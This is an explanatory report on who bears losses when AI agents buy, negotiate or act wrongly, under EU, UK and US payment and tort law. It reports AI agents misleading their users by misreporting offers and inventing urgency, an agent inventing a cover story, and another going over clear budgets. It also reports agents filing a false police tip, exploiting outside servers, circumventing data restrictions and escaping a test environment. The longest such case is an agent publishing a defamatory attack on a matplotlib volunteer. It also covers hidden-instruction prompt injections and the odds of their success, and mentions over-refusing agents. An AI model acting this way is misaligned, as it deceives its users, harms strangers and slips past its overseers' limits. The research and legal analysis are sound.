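Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. If she did not, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. She must report the payment without undue delay, and no later than 13 months after the money left her account.

It is unclear what consent means when software places the order. The bank can argue that she agreed that use of her card details or login would count as consent, and that the agent used them. She can argue that she consented to a €120 purchase, not a €300 one. The directive gives her some help, because a record of her card or login being used is not necessarily enough to prove that she authorised the payment.

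Most online payments also require strong customer authentication. The payer must confirm the payment with at least two of the following: something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as a phone) and something she is (such as a fingerprint). The confirmation must be tied to the amount and the recipient. If an agent tries to buy €300 boots, the user may see "€300" and the shop's name on her phone. She would notice a wrong price but might not notice that the agent had chosen the wrong boots. Once she approves the payment, she will struggle to argue that it was unauthorised.

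Banks may skip strong authentication for some payments, including many under €30. If a bank doesn't require it and the payment is unauthorised, the payer bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently. If the bank does require it, she may have to bear up to €50 if someone stole or misused her card or login.

She bears the whole loss if she was grossly negligent, meaning seriously careless, in protecting her login. PSD2's preamble gives the example of keeping security credentials beside a card where others can easily find them. A European who writes her PIN on her card might therefore lose her limit on liability, while an American who does the same keeps her $50 limit.

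Sharing a banking password with an agent may therefore be riskier in the EU. The main exception is a licensed payment initiation service, a firm that starts payments from accounts at other banks. A customer may use one without breaching her duty to protect her credentials. If it makes an unauthorised payment, her bank refunds her first and can then recover the money from the firm if the firm was at fault. This arrangement does not cover an unlicensed agent that types in her password.

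PSD2 also allows a refund for some authorised payments. The payer can ask for her money back within eight weeks if the payment went through the shop, her authorisation did not state the exact amount, and the charge exceeds what she could reasonably have expected. This could help someone who let a shop charge her card each time her agent reordered something. It is less likely to help with an ordinary checkout, where the agent approves an exact price.

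On 27 November 2025, Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement to replace much of PSD2 with a directly applicable Payment Services Regulation. According to Parliament's summary, a payment that a fraudster initiates or changes would count as unauthorised. If a thief hijacked a user's agent, this would strengthen the user's case for a refund, although the bank could still argue that the agent initiated the payment. Banks would also have to refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. The new rules have a transition period, so PSD2 still governs payments in December 2026.

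### Refunds in the UK

The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 are based on PSD2 and use the same idea of consent. The customer's maximum share is £35 instead of €50.

In the UK, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 generally makes a credit card issuer liable alongside the shop for misrepresentation or breach of contract if the purchase costs more than £100 and no more than £30,000. A user could therefore claim from the issuer if her agent paid a fake shop, but not merely because it chose the wrong boots.

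The other rule concerns bank transfers. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending money to another UK account, up to £85,000 per claim. The rule covers transfers that the consumer authorised, which firms don't normally refund. But it is meant for cases where a fraudster deceives the consumer. If the fraudster deceived only the consumer's agent, the firm might say that the rule doesn't apply. The consumer could reply that the payment was unauthorised, since she neither made it nor was tricked into it.

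### Boots, a fake shop and an empty account

The table applies the US and EU rules to three kinds of incident, two of which have two versions. It shows the most the user could lose under payment law, before any return, chargeback or voluntary refund. In each case, she did not approve the payment herself and reports the loss the next day. Where a cell gives two figures, the lower one applies if the payment counts as unauthorised.

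| What the agent does | US debit card or bank transfer | US credit card | EU card or bank transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys boots for 300 instead of running shoes, and the boots arrive | $300 | $300 | €50 or €300 |
| Pays a fake shop 400 for shoes that never arrive | $50 or $400 | $0 | €50 or €400 |
| Follows hidden text on a web page and buys a thief a phone for 400 | $50 or $400 | $0 or $400 | €50 or €400 |
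| Sends 5,000 to the wrong person by mistake, emptying an account whose password the user shared | $5,000 | Not a card payment | €50 or €5,000 |
| Sends the same 5,000 to a thief who has hijacked it | $50 or $5,000 | Not a card payment | €50 or €5,000 |

The EU figure of €50 falls to zero if the bank did not require strong authentication. In the last two cases, the user could lose the full €5,000 even if the payment was unauthorised, because the bank may argue that sharing the password was grossly negligent.

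When an agent buys from a fake shop, the user's options depend heavily on which card was used. With a US credit card, she can dispute the charge as a billing error because nothing arrived, so it doesn't matter whether her agent had authority. With a debit card, she would have to argue that the shop obtained her card number through fraud. Her bank may reply that her agent willingly placed the order, and she may need to rely on a chargeback.

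Returning the boots is usually the best remedy, under the EU's right to withdraw or a US shop's own returns policy. Whoever received the $5,000 by mistake may owe it back, but the user would have to find them and might have to sue.

### The bankers and the consumer lawyers

The Consumer Bankers Association based its white paper on a two-day symposium with banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates. The association says the liability caps helped electronic payments flourish by giving people the confidence to stop using cash and cheques. It also warns that customers who share a login with an agent may fall into an "access device" trap.

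The association doesn't present this as a good outcome, but it also has its members' interests to protect. It worries that banks would have to refund more unauthorised payments, and that a single fault in a popular agent could cause more disputes than the banks' systems can handle.

The CBA white paper favours private rules that bind everyone involved, including the companies that develop agents. Card networks already use private rules, and they can change them faster than Congress can change a statute. In the press release *CBA Releases White Paper Examining Agentic AI*, Loyd stressed that the paper does not call for immediate new regulation. Only a small minority at the symposium favoured legislation.

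The paper also records a proposal to adapt the system for correcting credit reports, so that a customer could obtain the data behind an agent's decision and challenge it. This would help a user show that her agent had ignored a €120 limit. But symposium participants worried that the process would be too slow for agents that make many purchases.

The National Consumer Law Center (2026), a non-profit that represents low-income consumers, took part in the symposium but draws a different conclusion. On 14 August it sent comments to Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee. It argued that consumer protection law applies whatever technology a company uses, and urged Congress to reject safe harbours, which would shield companies from liability. It said safe harbours would move costs from firms to consumers, who cannot control the risk as firms can.

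It demands that consumers who use agents at least keep their rights over unauthorised use, errors, chargebacks and disputes. It leaves open who is liable when an agent spends more than its user intended, and says it is watching the case law.

The two groups therefore disagree more about who should fill the gap than about what the law says. The association would begin with industry rules, while the centre wants Congress to ensure that existing rights apply fully. The centre's argument about control is persuasive when a bank uses AI to make its own decisions, but weaker when a customer brings her own agent, because the bank may not see the agent or its instructions. But industry rules offer little assurance if the companies that write them can later narrow the protection.

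Keeping the existing rights would also not be enough to get the user her $300 back for the boots. If she disputes the payment, the bank has to investigate, but it can do so properly and still conclude that she is liable even though her agent exceeded her instructions. Changing that result would require the CFPB to revise its comments or Congress to change the law.

### What kind of ruling would settle it

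On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) said that regulators were reportedly examining how banks assign liability for agents and whether banks were treating customers unfairly. Such an inquiry could make banks change their warnings but leave open what counts as authorised. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

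For debit cards and bank transfers, the CFPB could resolve most of the uncertainty by adding to its official comments. It would need to say whether giving a password to an agent counts as giving it to the provider, and whether the exception still applies after a thief takes control. It should also explain how a customer withdraws an agent's authority. For example, switching off the agent's access in the bank's app could count as telling the bank.

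A federal appeals court could answer the same questions for the states it covers. The most useful case would involve a hijacked agent, a shared password and clear logs, because the court would then have to decide who initiated the transfer. A case about an agent that just bought the wrong boots would leave that question open. Such cases may be slow to reach the courts, because many customers have agreed to arbitration and few people will sue over $300.

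The question is harder to settle with one decision for credit cards, because authority depends on US state law. A ruling under New York law that an agent has apparent authority would not bind courts applying California law. In the EU, a national court could ask the Court of Justice whether a payer consents to a payment that her software makes outside her instructions, and the answer would apply in every member state.

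## How often agents depart from instructions, and whether users can catch it

Payment law often makes the user pay when her agent exceeds its limits. That seems fair if she could have supervised the agent and did not. Whether she could have supervised it depends on how often agents go wrong and whether she would notice.

Agents fail their users for different reasons. An agent may make an error, such as overlooking a cheaper pair of shoes. It may be disloyal, usually because its provider built it to favour someone else. Or an outsider may manipulate it. An error or disloyalty is a reason to blame the provider, unless the user's instructions caused it. If an outsider manipulated the agent, the outsider is the wrongdoer but often can't be found, and the other parties dispute who should have prevented the manipulation.

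Researchers have studied all of these, mostly in simulated markets and with models that developers have since replaced.

### Page position, labels and product text

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES. The agent saw a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and picked one. They used real listings for eight kinds of goods, from toothpaste to washing machines, and randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each. The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which now have successors.

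The agents followed explicit instructions well. When the researchers set a budget or named a colour or brand, these models almost never failed.

The models did worse when asked only for a good product for a typical person. When one listing was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When the only difference was a rating 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the higher-rated listing about 15% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 about 29%. Both kinds of mistake were less common when the differences were larger.

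The table shows how often each model would choose a product after a single change, if it would otherwise choose that product 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

A product's position also affected the agents' choices. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, a seller whose shoes moved from the bottom row to the top could charge roughly €120 instead of €60 without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move was worth only about 17% of the price.

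Users could do little about this position bias. Telling the agent to ignore position barely helped, and the bias remained when the agent received a plain list of products instead of a web page. Users could not easily learn to correct for it either, because an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched the model's preference from the bottom row to the top.

The position effect is an error, and a shop that knows about it can exploit it by choosing what goes in the top row. Trusting an "Overall Pick" label is more defensible, since human shoppers do it too. The small penalty for sponsored products suggests these models did not favour advertisers by default. But the researchers tested the models in their own software, not in a commercial assistant whose provider earns commissions.

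Sellers can also write product descriptions to appeal to agents. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite one product's description, without inventing features, and ran 200 trials before and after. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but the others produced large gains, up to 23.6 percentage points. An accurate description is hard to call manipulation, even if its author wrote it to appeal to software.

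The study did not compare agents with humans, so it does not show that agents choose worse than their users would. The agents also could not open product pages, where they might have corrected some mistakes.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much a seller's wording is worth in money. They showed a model two matched products, either headphones or coffee machines, and added one sentence to the description of one. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models and tested GPT-4o, already an old model by then, most fully.

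When prices were equal, six of the wordings looked equally powerful, each winning at least 95% of the time. But their value to the seller ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price, or €1.60 to €21.40 on a €100 pair of shoes.

Some of these sentences may give an agent a good reason to pay more, such as a true statement that 10,000 customers chose the product. But one of the largest premiums came from describing a product with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and its rival with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". Those sentences state the same fact, so an agent that pays extra for the first product is making an error. Its user may not notice, because the product would look sensible and the price plausible.

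### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market in which agents represented both customers and businesses, all of them invented. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that served particular dishes and had parking, question the restaurants' agents, receive offers and pay. The models included GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which their developers have also replaced.

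Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. In some tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying quickly than from improving its food or lowering its prices.

Agents got worse results when they had more options. The researchers measured what each order was worth to the customer minus its price, and counted an order as worthless if it lacked anything the customer required. When agents received 100 search results instead of three, that value fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and only 4% with GPT-4o. Most agents contacted a few businesses no matter how many they could choose from.

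Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to mistakes, not conflicting interests, because the agents had no reason to serve anyone else. A provider could make one of these mistakes less common with ordinary software that makes the agent wait for several offers before paying. A user who receives a suitable meal at an acceptable price has no obvious sign that her agent ignored two better offers.

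### Budgets and bargaining

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had agents haggle over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had instructions to reject any deal above its budget. The researchers tested nine models at five budget levels, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. No reasonable seller would accept a price within the lowest budget, so the right decision at that level was to walk away.

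| Buyer's model | Rate of going over budget |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% |
| o3 | 2.73% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% |

All nine models are now old. The best negotiator overall, o3, went over budget more often than GPT-4o-mini. No buyer's agent exceeded a budget set at or above the retail price, but such a budget is seldom hard to keep. The agents that overspent had tighter budgets, which matter most to people with little money.

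These agents broke a clear instruction, so it would be hard to blame the user's wording. But the budget was only text in the model's prompt. A limit enforced by the user's wallet or bank would have blocked the payment.

Such a limit would not have stopped some of the weaker models from paying more than the retail price when their budget was 20% above it. These models had often told the seller their budget, against their instructions. The seller then asked for a price close to that budget, which was not dishonest.

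Zhu and colleagues also compared strong and weak models in 39 negotiations that ended in a deal whichever models took part. Buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than buyers who used DeepSeek-R1. Sellers with weaker models received 7% to 14% less. The average payment was over $1.4 million because the goods included houses, so these percentages mostly reflect the most expensive items and are weak evidence about cheaper ones, such as shoes.

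Later work suggests that some of these weaknesses persist. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that agents could work out what the other side wanted but did not reliably use that knowledge to get a better deal. Their final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. A seller may therefore get a higher price from a buyer's agent by starting high, as he might from an inexperienced human buyer.

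### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 trial in which AI agents traded employees' belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend in an office marketplace and negotiated without human involvement. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

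Anthropic ran the market four times and used only one run for the actual exchange. Two runs used its best model of the time, Claude Opus 4.5, for everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Anthropic has since replaced both models.

People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

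The people with Haiku did not notice a difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Tossing a coin for each person would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

Users also could not make up the difference by giving better instructions. Some told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on what they paid when buying, or on what they received when selling once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices.

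The experiment was small, and the participants were volunteers trading cheap goods with colleagues. Anthropic also sells models, so it benefits commercially from evidence that its better one is worth having. But *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts between companies, also found that more capable models got more of the gains and were better at refusing contracts that would lose money.

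A weak agent can serve its user badly without being disloyal, and the user may not know which model the provider has assigned. If a company moved free users to a cheaper model without telling them, those users could lose money on each purchase even if they gave good instructions. This is a stronger reason for providers to disclose the model than for users to supervise their agents more closely.

Other mistakes were easy to spot. Claude bought one employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another agent, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up a story about moving into a new home. Nobody was hurt, but a similar made-up story in a second-hand car sale could expose the user to a misrepresentation claim.

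### Agents under pressure to serve someone else

The agents in these markets had no commission to earn. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes an experiment by Salvi and colleagues that introduced a conflict of interest, with 2,012 human participants. A shopping assistant tried to persuade people to choose e-books that the researchers had randomly designated as sponsored. Many more people chose sponsored books with this assistant than when the books merely appeared prominently in search results.

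The assistant was disloyal by design, and the company that wrote its instructions would be responsible for that. Whether it harmed users is less clear. When the researchers offered participants $1 in place of the book, those who had used the persuasive assistant were not significantly less likely to keep the book. They may have been satisfied with it, or $1 may have been too little to reveal a difference.

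An agent meant to be loyal to its user can also give in to the other party. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested whether 13 models stayed on their user's side when the other party pushed back. Even with added instructions about loyalty, a Claude Sonnet model harmed the user's interests in 19.4% of cases. Some other models were too cautious and refused too often. Extra instructions and training mostly reduced one of these problems while making the other worse.

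*Loyal Agents* (2026) notes that most benchmarks measure whether an agent completes a task, and rarely whether it protects its user's interests. An agent that buys a pair of shoes on time but at the wrong price would pass many of these benchmarks.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Some departures from instructions affect strangers. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions that Claude models had taken on real websites. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one occurred on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out.

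Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that an AI model reached a page that described an unsolved homicide and included a police tip form. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description of a suspect. A spam filter caught the message before it reached detectives.

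Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions from Anthropic's report. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions".

The model made an error that Anthropic's instructions did not rule out. Nobody had attacked the model, and nobody stood to gain from the tip. A household would struggle to write better rules than the company that built the model. A list of forbidden acts has to anticipate every harmful one. Listing permitted acts instead avoids that problem but makes the agent less useful, because most websites require users to fill in a form for something.

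The police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip. A private user who doesn't read her agent's logs might never find out about such a tip.

The same disclosure included cases of Claude models exploiting software flaws on outside servers and getting around restrictions on data that its owners sold. Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

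These individual cases do not show how common such behaviour is. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may need dozens to finish a task. If a million users each gave an agent one task a day that took 30 completions, a rate of exactly 0.01% would mean 3,000 responses a day that circumvented restrictions. The true number could be much lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit, or higher if the monitoring missed some. Many of these responses would also do no harm.

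### How often hidden instructions work

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses try to manipulate customers' agents. Some businesses invented awards or reviews, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The most aggressive hid fake system instructions in their descriptions.

Hidden instructions had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 mostly resisted them too, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had some trouble with the strongest ones. GPT-4o and two small open models did much worse, often sending all their payments to the dishonest business. People can run the small models on their own computers at no charge per request, but someone who does this to save money may get an agent that is far easier to hijack, and no provider will have added safeguards.

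Developers report their own tests in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. The attack success rates in these documents depend on the attack, the safeguards in use and the number of attempts allowed. A rate for a single attempt can be misleading because attackers can try repeatedly or target many agents. If each attempt independently succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). At the same rate, an attacker who plants instructions on a web page that 10,000 agents read once each can expect to hijack about 100 of them.

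The risk to one user also depends on how often her agent encounters attacks, which laboratory tests cannot measure. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains hidden instructions, each attack succeeds 1% of the time, and her agent reads 20 pages per task. Her agent would then be hijacked about once in 50,000 tasks. If attackers began to target shopping agents and one page in 100 contained hidden instructions, the same agent would be hijacked about once in 500 tasks.

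Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the first version of Anthropic's vending-machine agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. Anthropic then improved the models and added a second AI as "CEO", and the machine did much better in the company's offices. The Wall Street Journal losses mentioned earlier came after those improvements. Good results with one group of people therefore don't guarantee good results with another that tries harder to exploit the agent.

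### What a user can see before she approves

The usual answer to these problems is to ask the user to confirm each purchase. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a user stays involved in a negotiation. The study ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Although these two now have successors, they are much closer to current models than those in the 2025 studies. Another model played the user, who could answer the agent's questions and had to consent to the final deal.

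An active user improved the result by 13.7% on average, and one who gave information only at the start improved it by 7%. A user who kept replying without contributing what she knew, with messages such as "I'll leave it to you", did not improve it.

The agents also misled their users in 14.3% of the games, by misreporting an offer, claiming to have done something they had not, or pressing the user to hurry for no reason. In one case, an agent told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. In another, an agent gave its user two minutes to object, although the game had no time limit. These behaviours were not linked to better or worse outcomes for the user, so they look more like errors than a plan to benefit someone else. A language model judged the transcripts and may have misclassified some of them.

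The user in this experiment could not see the conversation between the agents, so she had to rely on her own agent's summary. If that summary was false, she could approve the wrong deal even after reading it carefully.

The table shows which mistakes a user could catch on a confirmation screen that lists the basket and the total price, if she reads the screen.

| What went wrong | Can she see it? |
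|---|---|
| The agent ordered ten pairs of shoes instead of one | Yes |
| The agent chose something she already owns | Yes |
| The total is over her budget | Yes |
| An identical pair was cheaper further down the page | No |
| A stronger model would have bargained for a lower price | No |
| The agent misreported the shop's offer | Only if the shop supplies the details |
| The agent sent a false message to a stranger | No |

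Holding users responsible for what they approve is therefore reasonable for quantities and totals, but much less so for a poor choice that looks normal.

Reading each order before approving it also takes time. In the earlier example, an agent orders the wrong quantity once in 5,000 purchases, and each mistake costs €80. A user who spends ten seconds checking each order would spend almost 14 hours to catch one mistake, saving less than €6 an hour. Many people would sensibly stop checking. If the agent made that mistake once in 50 purchases, she would save €80 for about eight minutes' work. So whether it is careless to approve orders without reading them depends on the error rate, which the provider can measure but the user can only guess.

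None of these experiments measured how often real people approve purchase requests without reading them, or whether they read less after an agent has been right fifty times in a row. An approval rate alone would not show this, because a user who approves 99% of requests may be inattentive or may have an agent that is right 99% of the time.

People may want to make the final decision even when it costs them money. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) summarises a 2026 experiment by Zhu and colleagues with more than 200 people. Participants preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, but they got better outcomes from an AI that acted for them.

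### Field data on the rate of harm

Measuring how often personal agents cause harm requires counting ordinary tasks as well as failures. Published lists of incidents don't include the number of ordinary tasks. Complaints and payment disputes would miss any harm that users never notice.

A better method would be to take a random sample of completed purchases and compare each with the user's original request and the offers available at the time. If only one purchase in 5,000 goes wrong, reviewers would need about 480,000 purchases to find 96 errors, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. A provider with a million users who each make fifty purchases a year handles that many in four days. Software could check most of them for wrong quantities and prices over budget, and people could review the rest.

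Reviewers would also need details of any commissions from shops, and full logs to tell whether an agent was hijacked or made a mistake. The provider holds most of this information and has a reason to classify doubtful cases as user error, so a regulator or an independent researcher should be able to check a sample.

Researchers could directly test how well users supervise agents by adding harmless mistakes to confirmation screens, with users' prior consent, and cancelling the orders afterwards. They could compare how many mistakes people catch in their first week and after six months. To find out whether agents do more harm than good, they could randomly assign people to shop alone, with an agent that asks before buying, or with one that does not.

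Harm to third parties would still be the hardest to count. If an agent gives away a neighbour's phone number, the provider's purchase records do not show it, and the neighbour can report it only if he learns that an agent was involved.

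## Whether a person harmed by someone else's agent can find who ran it

Refund rights and shop terms don't protect a stranger whom an agent defames or whose files it deletes. To be compensated, the stranger has to find the person who ran the agent, show that this person is legally responsible, and collect damages. In the best-documented case so far, the person who ran the agent came forward only anonymously.

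### The attack on a matplotlib volunteer

Scott Shambaugh told the story in four blog posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which code changes to accept.

In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun, also known as MJ Rathbun, proposed a small speed improvement to the project's code on GitHub. Willison (2026), a software developer who covered the case on his blog, thought the proposal was clearly AI-generated. Crustacean emoji on the account's profile suggested that the agent was running on OpenClaw.

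Shambaugh closed the proposal because matplotlib requires that a human understand any new code. He had also set the task aside as an exercise for new programmers, and describing it had taken him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted it from a human either.

The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words in which it accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. It had searched his past contributions and the wider internet for material, and presented invented details as fact. It later apologised but continued to propose code to other projects.

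About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then had to withdraw an article about the incident because it included quotations from him that an AI tool had made up. He limited the damage by publishing his own account the same day, but the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* notes that he gave up a great deal of privacy by going public.

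GitHub's activity data show that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh considers this pattern good evidence that the agent was running on its own, but someone could still have sent it instructions during those hours.

### What the operator had and had not instructed

The agent's user, whom Shambaugh calls the operator, came forward about six days after the attack and described the project as a social experiment. The agent ran OpenClaw on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the system, and had its own accounts. This setup protected the operator's personal data but did not protect strangers from the agent.

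According to the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, to blog frequently about its work, and to check for replies and answer them. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually wrote something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running, for reasons the statement does not give.

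OpenClaw agents also have a file called SOUL.md, which describes their personality. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". Under the file's rules, the agent could not be an "asshole" or leak private material, but everything else was "fair game". The agent could edit the file, and the operator does not know when some of the more combative lines appeared.

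The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no company saw everything the agent was doing. One company's model might have searched for material about Shambaugh while another's did the writing.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. The agent produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have, in a style different from the operator's. But the operator is anonymous, may have made up the statement and the SOUL.md file, and could have messaged the agent at any time. A lawyer would also ask about one line of the statement, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", although the context suggests that the operator left out "not".

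The exact scenario would matter a great deal in court, although Shambaugh thinks it matters little because personalised harassment is now easy to produce and hard to trace in either case.

### Defamation

Defamation law fits this case best because it compensates people for damage to their reputation. In the US, Shambaugh would have to prove that the operator published a false and damaging statement of fact about him and was at least negligent. If a court considered him a public figure in the debate over AI-written code, he would have to show that the operator knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Calling him insecure is probably a protected opinion, so he would have to rely on the invented details.

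If the operator ordered the attack, the operator published it. If not, Shambaugh would have to argue that the operator was negligent in giving the agent a blog, telling it to post often and never checking the posts. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law on civil wrongs, a person can publish something through negligence. People are also liable if they know of defamatory material on property they control and unreasonably leave it there. If courts applied that rule to blogs, it could be his strongest argument, because the post stayed up after the operator had heard about the complaints.

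*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) revisits a leading US case on AI and defamation. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist did not believe the answer. The attack on Shambaugh was public and some readers believed it, so that defence would not help the operator.

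In the EU, a public post about a named person probably falls outside the GDPR's household exemption, so a victim there might also have a data protection claim.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, Shambaugh would need to prove that the operator was careless and that the harm was foreseeable. The operator let an agent with a combative personality publish without review, which is decent evidence of carelessness. The operator also isolated the agent from personal data, which suggests they knew it might misbehave.

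Foreseeability is harder to show, because Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind outside a laboratory. The publicity his case received will make it harder for later operators to claim they could not have foreseen one.

Negligence law also gives little compensation for a damaged reputation or hurt feelings alone, and is more useful when an agent causes physical damage. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is adequate if even reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Under negligence law, a victim of a careful user's agent would have to bear his own loss.

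### Liability as for a dog or an employee

The law sometimes holds people liable for harm they took care to avoid. Under the traditional common-law rule, a dog's owner who was not careless is liable only if she knew or should have known that the dog was dangerous, though many US states have stricter laws on dog bites. Applied to agents, the traditional rule would cover a user who keeps running an agent after it has attacked someone. It would not have helped Shambaugh, because he was the first known victim of the agent that attacked him. An agent's good record is also weaker evidence of safety than a dog's, because a new model can change the agent's behaviour overnight.

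German law makes the keeper of a pet liable without fault, but lets the keeper of a working animal escape liability by proving that they took care. Private people therefore face the stricter rule, whereas the EU's AI Act treats them more leniently. The German rule covers injury and property damage, but not harm to reputation.

An employer's liability for employees' wrongs generally covers only what they do within the scope of their work. Shambaugh could argue that the attack was within the agent's job, because the operator had told it to blog about its work and respond to reviewers, and the post was an attempt to get its code accepted. This argument is weaker when the harm has nothing to do with the task. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage, for which the company would not always be liable. The victims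 could still sue the employee, but a person harmed by an agent cannot sue the agent, because it is software.

### Suing GitHub or the model companies

US law generally protects platforms such as GitHub from liability for what others post. In the EU, a platform can lose its protection if it receives a clear notice of illegal content and leaves it up, so a victim may get a post removed without knowing who was behind it.

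To sue a model company, Shambaugh would have to find out whose model wrote the post. In 1948 California's Supreme Court let an injured man recover damages from two hunters who had both fired carelessly, even though he could not show whose shot hit him. To use that rule, Shambaugh would have to show that every model company he sued had been careless, including those whose models only fixed bugs.

### Crimes nobody intended

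An operator who orders an agent to extort money commits extortion, just as if they had written the threat themselves. Prosecuting an operator who gave no such order is much harder, because extortion, stalking and hacking laws normally require intent or knowledge.

eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) raised this question after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July, which their developers had not anticipated. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

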